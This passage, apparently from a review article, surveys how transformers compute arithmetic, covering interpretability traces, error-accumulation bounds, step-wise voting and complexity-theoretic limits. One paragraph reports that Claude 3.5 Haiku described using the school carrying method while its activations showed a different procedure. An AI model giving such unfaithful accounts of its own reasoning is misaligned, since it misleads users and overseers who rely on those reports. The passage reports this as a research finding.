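Bai and colleagues found a related structure in the transformer that had learned four-digit multiplication. In its last layer, the digits lie at the corners of two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, which together form a prism. Six periodic terms accounted for a median of 99% of the variation, compared with about 56% if the ten digits were assigned random numbers, so the pattern is real. The network that failed to learn multiplication showed no obvious arrangement.

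The clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 fits both, because it follows a rule about last digits and its response repeats with a period of 10. The dispute is mostly about whether the neurons form one organized calculation.

### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic found both kinds of ingredient in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's 2024 models. They traced its activity using features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network extracts and that people can often interpret. When the model added 36 and 59, one path produced a rough estimate, near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to produce a sum ending in 5, and the two paths together gave 95.

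When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, so the tens digit stayed the same but the last digit changed. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave a less tidy result, 91.

When asked how it had reached its answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this school method in the activations. A written explanation can therefore describe a procedure that the model did not follow, which is another reason for caution about studies that rely on written steps.

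The feature that combines 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. It helped the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The model had evidently learned a piece of addition that it could use wherever addition was needed.

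Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the same kind of reuse in three Llama models. They presented each calculation in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. Accuracy depended heavily on the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications with answers below 1,000 right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. Yet a small set of neurons was important in all three formats.

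Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

They infer that the failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from the use of separate mechanisms. The repair rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the copied activations come from the later layers, where the successful run has already begun to form its answer. Copying them may simply transfer the correct answer. The experiment does show that the neurons represent answers in much the same way in all three formats.

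### Pattern matching or an algorithm?

Combining rough rules can be a valid way to calculate. If a model has narrowed the sum of 36 and 59 to between 88 and 97 and knows that the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. It doesn't matter much that the model has memorized that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5, because people who use the school method have memorized that too.

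However, the method does not extend easily to longer numbers. Adding two nine-digit numbers this way would still require an estimate accurate to within ten, with nearly every digit right. The school method just repeats the same small step more times. A bag of heuristics can therefore be more general than recalling individual answers and still fail on longer numbers, as GPT-3 did.

One way to narrow this down would be to withhold some problems from training, as Hu and colleagues did with sums near 50 + 50, and then test whether the heuristics still work on them. If a neuron for results around 100 did not activate on the withheld problems, it would have learned a set of examples. If it activated as usual, the failure would have to come from somewhere else.

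Another test is to overwrite an intermediate value inside the network, much as Zhu and colleagues overwrote written carries. Bai and colleagues read the running value out of their network but did not overwrite it. If changing ĉ₃ from 49 to 59 left c₃ at 9, raised the next running value by one, and made all later digits consistent with that increase, that would be strong evidence that the network is following a procedure.

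Longer numbers would be the hardest test, because a general method has to apply the same step to digits in new positions. Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit numbers, and the attention tree they found is tied to particular positions in the text. Wei's automaton passes this test, but it learned its step from the correct rule. The test was not possible in the studies of Llama, Pythia and GPT-J, which used only numbers short enough to fit into one token.

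## The argument that errors accumulate with every step

Dziri and colleagues also wanted an argument that would hold whatever happens inside a model, since tracing the activations of one network shows only how that network calculates. They therefore turned their error propagation hypothesis into two propositions about probability, one for steps that do not depend on one another and one for steps that each use the result of the last.

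### Steps that do not depend on one another

To multiply 4,817 by 63,592, the school method multiplies 4,817 by each of the five digits of the other number and adds up the five rows. No row needs the result of another. Let n be the number of rows and ε the chance that the model gets a row wrong. Dziri and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and that the model adds up the rows perfectly. It can then reach the right answer in two ways:

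- Every row is right, which has a chance of (1 − ε)^n.
- At least one row is wrong, but the errors happen to cancel out in the sum. Dziri and colleagues call this a collision and assume that, once a row is wrong, its chance is less than some small number c_n.

Together these give an upper limit on success:

chance of a correct answer ≤ (1 − ε)^n + c_n × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

If the model gets 5% of rows wrong and collisions are negligible, it gets every row right 77% of the time with five rows and 36% of the time with twenty. In multiplication, collisions quickly become rarer as the number of rows grows, so the probability of a correct answer tends to zero.

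Dziri and colleagues argue that if a model gets even one product of an m-digit number and a single digit wrong, its chance of success tends to zero as the other number gets longer. This holds only if errors in different rows of the long multiplication are independent, and they are not, because every row uses the same m-digit number. Suppose a model's only mistake is 4,817 × 6. It will fail on almost every long number multiplied by 4,817, since almost every long number contains a 6. But it will make no mistakes with the other 8,999 four-digit numbers, so its overall accuracy will stay above 99.9%.

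### Steps that build on one another

The work within a row is sequential, because each carry feeds into the next column. The same is true of the best totals in the number-list task and the rounds of elimination in the logic puzzles. Let s_n be the chance that the model has the right value after n such steps. There are again two ways for this to happen. The previous value was right and the model does the step correctly, or the previous value was wrong and the model still arrives at the right one. If the chance of such a recovery is at most c, then

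s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_{n−1} + c(1 − s_{n−1}) = (1 − ε − c)s_{n−1} + c.

Starting from s_1 = 1 − ε and applying this repeatedly gives

s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)^{n−1} × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

If ε + c < 1, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the chance of success is, in the limit, at most c/(c + ε). At that level, as many runs recover at each step as go wrong.

The table shows the limit on success for a model with an error rate of 1% per step (ε = 0.01).

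| Steps | No recovery | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| No end | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Recovery makes little difference over ten steps, but over a long calculation it matters as much as the error rate. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than ε. They reason that when a step can produce many values, a model working from a wrong value will seldom reach the right one by chance. A variant of the proposition covers problems with several valid routes to the answer. In that variant, ε is the chance of leaving a valid route, and c is an upper bound on the chance of returning to one.

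For both propositions, the main text of their paper mistakenly says that the probability of a wrong answer decreases exponentially with n. The proofs show that the upper bound on the probability of a right answer decreases exponentially. In the sequential case, this bound falls towards c/(c + ε), which is not necessarily zero.

### A check against GPT-4's scores

If a model's error rate per step is the same for small and large problems, its score at one size predicts its score at others. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. Each of these problems takes nine one-digit products, so if nine equally reliable steps produced that score, each step was right 94.3% of the time. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen one-digit products, so GPT-4 should have scored about 39% (0.943^16), but it scored 4%.

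Qiu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, with 100 problems for each combination of lengths. Their results allow the same comparison at other sizes.

| Digits in the two numbers | One-digit products | Predicted at 94.3% per step | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 79% | 97% |
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 59% | 60% |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | 49% | 25% or 29%, depending on the order |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 39% | 6% |
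| 5 and 5 | 25 | 23% | 0% |

The prediction is too low for small problems and much too high for large ones, and counting the steps differently would not fix this. With a constant error rate per step, accuracy would fall from 60% on three-digit problems to 6% on four-digit ones only if the four-digit problems took about five and a half times as many steps. By any reasonable count, the school method takes only about twice as many.

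A constant error rate therefore cannot explain most of GPT-4's decline. Either each step became less reliable in larger problems, or GPT-4 was not working through these steps at all. The matching hypothesis would also predict a steep drop, but other explanations fit the scores too. The scores are also consistent with the propositions, which set only an upper limit on accuracy. In June 2026, a test by sanand0 showed that current models can handle far larger problems.

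### What the propositions leave out

Neither proof uses any property of transformers. Dziri and colleagues say that the propositions apply to any high-performing solver, which includes a person with pencil and paper. Someone who has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never checks their work also has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error. To conclude that transformers are especially limited, one would have to show that their error rate is unusually high or that they seldom recover from errors, and the propositions assume values for both.

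They also don't apply to a solver whose basic steps are perfect, since they require ε to be above zero. Even when ε is above zero, the decline may be too small to matter until a calculation has very many steps. At one error per million steps, a thousand-step calculation still succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The assumption that errors are independent matters less than it seems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* calls the formula (1 − ε)^N an "ideal" law because real errors may be related. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that if one error makes the next more likely, success can only be lower than the formula predicts. But at the same average error rate, clustered errors usually leave more runs error-free. Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong in ten-step problems. About 60% of its runs are flawless if the errors are independent,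 compared with 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of runs.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) state in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the chance of a flawless run depends only on how often the model errs at each step after getting every earlier step right. They found that an error makes another more likely at the next step, but this does not change the chance of a flawless run, because the run already contains an error.

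The assumption that models rarely recover from errors is more doubtful. When Dziri and colleagues analyzed the written steps for the puzzles and number lists, they found many correct values that followed from wrong calculations. Models can also go back and check their work, which the propositions account for only if c is large enough to include it.

How well models correct their own errors without outside help is unclear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treated noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the first mistake, and fixing it as separate abilities. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors in that study, while the strongest of the three models corrected 16.7%. The stronger model got 94% of the problems right on the first attempt, against 66% for GPT-3.5, so its remaining errors were probably on harder problems.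 It also made few errors, about 30 if the figures cover the study's set of 500 word problems, and fixed about five of them.

### Errors at a few decisive tokens

A popular version of the argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, counts tokens instead of steps. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right only 37% of the time, and a long essay almost never is. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens are not equally risky. They cite studies in which only about 5–10% of tokens depended on distant context or could change a model's decision. The rest, such as the end of a common phrase, are easy to predict. They propose two error rates:

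chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^{n−k}

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of decisive tokens, e_key is the error rate for decisive tokens, and e_non is the error rate for the rest. If e_non is close to zero, errors accumulate with k rather than n.

If errors occur only at decisive tokens, long answers are much more reliable, but their accuracy can still decline exponentially with length. Suppose 9% of tokens are decisive, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has 90 decisive ones and is right 40% of the time. An answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 and is right about 0.01% of the time. To avoid this decline, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k, the number of decisive tokens, grows more slowly than n, the length of the answer. If k equals the square root of n, the 10,000-token answer has only 100 decisive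 tokens and a 37% chance of being right, and if k stops growing, the risk of error stops growing too.

That may be true of an essay, which can elaborate on a few main decisions at any length, but it is unlikely to be true of long multiplication. Doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the number of one-digit products, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they inferred the patterns of decline from other studies instead of fitting them to data.

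### Small improvements and long tasks

The same formula can also support a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success drops below a chosen level s. If each step is right with probability p and the model never recovers from an error, this number of steps H satisfies p^H = s, so

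H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model did not have to plan anything or know any facts, so mistakes had to come from carrying out the instructions.

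All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model had added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes did not automatically lower the score on later turns.

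To find the cause of the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, which suggests that the length of the text alone hurt their accuracy, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate. But the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, including the largest ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

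Self-conditioning helps explain why a model becomes more error-prone after its first mistake. It cannot explain the first mistake, which follows only correct steps, so it does not reduce the number of steps a model completes before it. In terms of the 2023 propositions, self-conditioning makes recovery less likely but does not change the error rate after correct steps.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue patterns in the text. They also worked out each turn without their reasoning from earlier turns in the text. Removing the history helped ordinary models too.

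In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5 never recovered from a mistake, it must have made about one error per 10,000 steps, but it may have made more and corrected some of them. Developers have since replaced these 2025 models. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

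### Voting at every step

Even one error per 10,000 steps would almost certainly ruin a task of a million steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi with a system that caught errors before the next step could use them. Each call gave the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini, only the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, the program kept asking the model until one answer had three more votes than any other.

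If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If a model errs on one move in a thousand, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about one in a billion. This raises the chance of completing a million moves without error from practically zero to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs slightly more than ten times as much computation.

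The 2023 propositions still apply to the whole system, but voting makes ε so small that a million steps are feasible. Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and repeated attempts do not keep making the same mistake. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never erred on the same move. In the full task, some errors coincided, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or very long, because the model's reasoning had usually gone wrong in those.

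Voting after every move also matters. If each vote covered a long sequence of moves, hardly any attempts would be right throughout, and the computation needed would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. In line with this, Sinha and colleagues found that voting on final answers only slightly lengthened the lists their models could add up. Another reason for the success was that the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, probably because each call started with a short, fresh text.

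### Is there an intrinsic limit?

Some researchers argue that a model working alone in one long text faces a limit that better training will not remove. Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate rises with each step because the model's attention is spread over more and more text. They tested 12 models on puzzles that involve sorting 8, 12 or 16 items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles needing ten swaps, 34% of those needing 30, and fewer than 10% of those needing more than 50.

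In Guo and colleagues' best fit for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The model's chance of success then drops to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with 34 if the rate had stayed at 2%. The other models reached 50% after between 19 and 31 steps. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy on longer puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign of a limit in the architecture.

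The decline is clear, but the explanation is less certain. Guo and colleagues estimated the error rates from final scores rather than measuring them at each step. The spread in attention that they measured would account for only about 11% of the rise, and they fine-tuned only one small model. A limit of about 30 steps cannot be general, since GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers. Keeping a running total is easier than tracking the order of 16 items while also choosing the moves, so the limit probably depends heavily on the task.

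Liao (2026) makes a more general argument in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the right conclusion minus that of the wrong one, given the model's current internal state, and assumes that every step makes correct and incorrect lines of reasoning harder to tell apart by at least a fixed factor. The advantage then shrinks exponentially and eventually becomes too small to rely on. If each step preserves 99% of it, for example, an initial advantage of 1 falls to 0.1 after about 229 steps.

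The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which Liao does not derive from how transformers work. A written scratchpad gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because what the model writes there does not gradually fade. If it writes a 7, the text still contains that 7 a thousand steps later, although the model may read the wrong digit. Liao's theorem also assumes no backtracking or outside checks. Liao does not conclude that long reasoning is impossible, and recommends dividing the work into shorter segments with a reset between them, much as Meyerson and colleagues did.

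Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, show that errors need not grow. They treat reasoning as a series of questions, each based on earlier questions and answers. The number φ limits how much a small change in a question can change the model's answer, and δ limits how much changes in earlier questions and answers can alter the next question. In the simplest case, the outcome depends on their product. If φδ is below 1, the effect of early errors fades and the total error stays bounded. If φδ equals 1, the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and if φδ is above 1, it can grow exponentially. Over eleven steps, the amplification factor in their formula is about 2 when φδ is 0.5, 10 when it is 1, and 1,023 when it is 2.

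The formula gives the worst case, so a particular model may do better. But without limits like φ and δ, even a tiny difference between the model's answers and the right ones can lead to an arbitrarily large final error. Keeping the error small also helps less with exact multiplication, where every digit has to be right, than with estimates.

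## What a transformer can compute in principle

Asking whether a transformer "can" do a task could mean asking any of three questions: whether some setting of its parameters solves the task, whether training would find that setting, and whether the trained network would run without the accumulating errors that Dziri and colleagues described. Most of the mathematical work on transformers addresses the first question, which researchers call expressivity.

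If no parameters let a transformer perform a task, training cannot teach it the task. But training can also fail when suitable parameters exist. GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after one kind of training and 0% after another, so suitable parameters existed in both cases.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. When it answers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, a longer problem gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of sequential steps in which one result can be used to compute the next.

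Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about a class of problems called TC⁰. The class is defined by circuits of threshold gates. A circuit is a computation graph whose values are all bits, and a threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least k, or at most k, of them are 1. A problem belongs to TC⁰ if such circuits solve it at every input length, with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

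Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the network has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens, which is enough to identify any position in the text. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) outlines the proof. Threshold circuits of constant depth can compute the embedding, the attention, the feed-forward block and the output, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives a constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

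Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the limit comes with parallelism, which is the architecture's main advantage because it lets developers train transformers on huge amounts of text. Any equally parallel design would probably face a similar limit.

The theorem limits how well transformers can check whether a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" contains a contradiction. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary algorithms solve in a reasonable time, as most specialists believe, then no transformer that answers immediately can do this correctly for lists of every length. The result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when they are short.

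### Why the bound does not explain the multiplication errors

Multiplication is in TC⁰. This may seem surprising, because the school method has a long chain of carries, but a different method avoids the chain. For two binary numbers of n bits each, it goes like this:

1. Multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, all at once. This gives n shifted rows to add up.
2. Cut the columns into blocks about log₂ n columns wide. Within a block, each row contributes less than n, so the total is below n². Threshold gates can compare it with every possible total simultaneously.
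3. Each total is at most twice as wide as its block, so it overlaps only with the next one. The totals from the even-numbered blocks therefore form one long number, and those from the odd-numbered blocks form another.
4. Add these two numbers. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one. Gates can check this for all columns at once.

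These steps need more gates for longer numbers, but they don't take longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* cites a proof that even dividing numbers and multiplying a list of them can be done in constant depth.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, which means only that the theorem does not rule it out. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a partial converse, that a suitable transformer can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit described in its prompt. Such a transformer could therefore multiply without writing any steps if its prompt contained a long enough set of instructions, though nobody has suggested that GPT-3 or GPT-4 worked this way.

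Dziri and colleagues wrote that all their tasks "belong to a class expressible by transformers", and they studied error accumulation to find out whether transformers were likely to solve tasks that they could solve in theory. They also took the failures as a hint that the known upper bound might be too generous. This doesn't follow, because they tested only parameters produced by training, while the bound is on what a transformer can compute with the best possible parameters.

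Their statement also holds for choosing non-adjacent numbers, although the textbook solution is a chain as long as the list. Let d_i be the difference between neighbouring best totals, dp_i − dp_{i+1}. The rule for dp_i then simplifies to

d_i = max(0, a_i − d_{i+1}).

Because the numbers in the list run from −5 to 5, d_i is always a whole number from 0 to 5. A solver moving along the list has to remember only the current value, and each step can only merge some of the six possible values or reverse their order. Shallow threshold circuits can combine any number of such steps.

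It is less clear whether a transformer can solve the logic puzzles in principle. For any fixed maximum size, some circuit solves them all, if only by storing every answer. It is doubtful that a transformer can solve puzzles of unlimited size, because logic puzzles in general can be as hard as satisfiability problems, the standard example of hard problems in computer science.

### Finding a grandparent

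Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for a limit closer to everyday language. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people ("John's mother is Helen"), then the mothers of those mothers ("Helen's mother is Ruth"), and finally asks for John's grandmother. The answer is a composition of two functions, f(g(x)), where x is John, g gives the mother of each person in the first list, and f does the same for the second.

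They proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably once n is large enough. In the proof, three people each have part of the prompt. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye does not know that Helen is the person who matters, so to guarantee a correct answer she has to describe her entire list, which takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists must produce the same message. Those lists differ on someone's mother, and if the answer depends on that person's mother, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

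An attention layer is in the same position. Each head computes a weighted average over all the tokens, and the part of that average that comes from the second list is Faye's message. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, it contains H(d + 1)p bits. The extra 1 is for the sum of the weights, which Xavier needs in order to work out the average. So one layer must fail for some lists whenever

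n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p.

With 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 12,480 bits, and the layer starts to fail at about 1,200 people. Peng and colleagues show that when the message is R bits too short, the chance of a wrong answer, averaged over random lists and questions, is at least R/(3n log₂ n). For 2,000 people, this bound is 14%. The bound stays below one in three however long the lists are, but the actual error rate may be higher.

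The theorem does not depend on any unproved assumption, but it covers only one layer, and released models have dozens. A second layer can use the first layer's output, so once the first has identified Helen, the second can look up Helen's mother. Wang and colleagues' network did much the same with made-up facts, except that training had not stored all the facts in the layers where they were needed.

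In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the argument to more layers. In their task, the model has to apply L functions in a row, but the prompt begins with the function to apply last. A token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model cannot use a function's inputs when it processes the text describing that function. They proved that a transformer with L layers fails at this task when the prompt is long enough, while a small one with L + 1 layers succeeds. Earlier limits for several layers had all relied on unproved conjectures.

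Chen and colleagues present the theorem as a theoretical justification for the failures that Dziri and colleagues observed. The sizes involved make this hard to accept. For a prompt of n tokens, the proof guarantees failure only if

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/16^L).

For two layers with the same heads and precision as before, n would have to be about 10^1,047. A multiplication problem with two four-digit numbers has around ten tokens. The theorem establishes that each additional layer adds something that could be replaced only by a large increase in width. It does not establish whether a model with dozens of layers should be able to multiply four-digit numbers.

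### What writing the steps adds

All these limits apply to a model that answers without writing intermediate steps. When a model writes such steps, the network runs again after every token and can use what it has already written, so longer text allows more sequential steps of computation. In the grandmother example, writing "John's mother is Helen" turns one hard question into two easy look-ups. Chen and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve their task by writing L steps, although L layers cannot solve it without writing any.

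How much the steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal studied this in a later paper from 2023, and Abbe and colleagues summarize and sharpen their results in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* For a transformer with a fixed number of layers and an input of n tokens, the picture is this:

| Length of the written steps | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
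| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in "polynomial time" if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, as is true of most everyday algorithms. Chen and colleagues credit similar results to Feng and colleagues (2023) and Li and colleagues (2024). Feng and colleagues also showed that transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out dynamic programming, the technique behind the number-list task.

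This works because the model can write down one node of the computation graph at a time, and each value depends on only a few earlier ones. The drawback is that the text grows with the number of nodes.

Peng and colleagues asked whether a model could use far fewer steps than that. They proved that, for long chains of look-ups, a one-layer model must write out a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), where n is the number of entries in the list. The bound is weak at realistic sizes. With the constant in their proof and the same layer as before, the theorem would require ten steps only once the list had about 12 billion entries.

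These results make it harder to explain GPT-3's failure after scratchpad training by expressivity alone. A transformer of fixed depth can follow the school method for numbers of any length if it has room to write and enough precision to keep track of positions. GPT-3's training examples included the steps, but it still could not handle a fourth digit, which those examples had not covered.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

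Several of the limits hold only if certain classes of problems really are different, which nobody had proved when the papers appeared. Besides TC⁰, four of these classes matter here. NC¹ contains problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. L contains those that an algorithm can solve with very little memory, proportional to log n. NL is the same except that the algorithm may also make lucky guesses. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. Each class includes the ones before it:

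TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

The table lists what each result assumes.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A transformer answering at once cannot always tell whether if-then rules conflict (Merrill and Sabharwal) | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| It cannot always evaluate a circuit described in the prompt (Peng and colleagues) | L ≠ P |
| It cannot always tell whether one state is reachable from another by permitted steps (Peng and colleagues) | L ≠ NL |
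| Written steps let a fixed-depth transformer solve problems that it otherwise could not (Feng and colleagues) | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| One layer cannot always find a grandparent (Peng and colleagues) | None |
| L layers cannot always apply L functions in a row (Chen and colleagues) | None |

Peng and colleagues believe that the conditional results largely explain the 2023 failures, since multiplying two numbers amounts to evaluating a circuit. But their theorem is about a model that must evaluate any circuit it is given. Multiplication always uses the same family of circuits and is in TC⁰, so it is a much easier special case of that problem.

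In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted an assumption of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. None of the theorems in the table uses the hypothesis. The new algorithms beat that rate but still take far longer than polynomial time. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they do not speed up every problem of comparable difficulty.

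Other recent proofs concern classes closer to those in the table but don't settle any of these questions. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports an OpenAI proof that random choices add nothing to what algorithms in L can do. Random choices are different from the lucky guesses of NL, so the proof doesn't settle whether L equals NL. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Bill Gasarch reports proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P versus NP itself was still open when Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) in November.

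These results therefore do not refute the assumptions in the table, but the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to rely on them a little less. Peng and colleagues called L ≠ NL "broadly accepted", but many researchers had also built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### What training can find

Training may never reach the parameters that solve a task, even if they exist. It changes the parameters in small steps, and each step has to make the answers slightly better. If no small part of the problem gives any clue to the answer, the first steps have no way to improve the answers.

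Abbe and colleagues measure this with what they call the **globality degree** of a task, the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, provide a usable amount of information about the answer. The information is usable if, as the input gets longer, it shrinks no faster than one divided by a fixed power of the input's length.

In their main example, the network is given a list of links between 2n points and has to determine whether two particular points are connected. The links form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each. If the two points in question are in the same ring, they are always n links apart. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases, so they don't help determine the answer. The globality degree is therefore at least n.

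The researchers trained GPT-2-style networks with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task, using 512 new examples at each training step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy rose steeply with n. When n = 7, which means just 14 points, the smallest network had not learned the task after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples.

Rings matter because ordinary networks of links offer shortcuts. When Abbe and colleagues drew 24 links at random among 24 points, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. It seems to have relied partly on the fact that points with many links are more likely to be connected, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it could follow a path.

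They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove part of this for a variant of the ring task with either one ring or three. A network of polynomial size, trained from random parameters by a standard form of gradient descent, does not get noticeably better than guessing. The proof makes technical assumptions about the network, such as letting every token draw on every other, but does not rely on any unproved separation between complexity classes. A sufficiently deep transformer of polynomial size can express the ring task, so the result shows that a transformer can fail to learn a task it is able to express.

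Transformers can learn such a task if the training examples show the intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues trained the network to start at one of the two points and write down each point it passed until it reached the other point or returned to its start. Each step depends on only a few tokens, which lowers the globality degree from at least n to 3, and the network then learned the task easily. According to a second version of their theorem, letting the network write any intermediate text and rewarding only the final answer does not help. That version also assumes random starting parameters, so it does not cover reinforcement learning on models that can already reason in words.

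Even good steps did not guarantee that the method would work on longer paths. In another experiment, all the problems had 24 points, but the path was 6 links long in training and 12 in the test. The network learned to solve the training problems but failed the test. It succeeded when the researchers limited its input at each step to the question and the latest point, so that every step had the same form anywhere on the path.

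Multiplication resembles the ring task in that one or two input digits are almost no help in predicting the middle digits of the product of two five-digit numbers. The comparison is only suggestive, because globality describes what happens as problems grow, and five digits is one fixed size. But the resemblance would explain why Bai and colleagues' network got stuck on the middle digits when trained on answers alone.

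## What the failures do and do not show about reasoning ability

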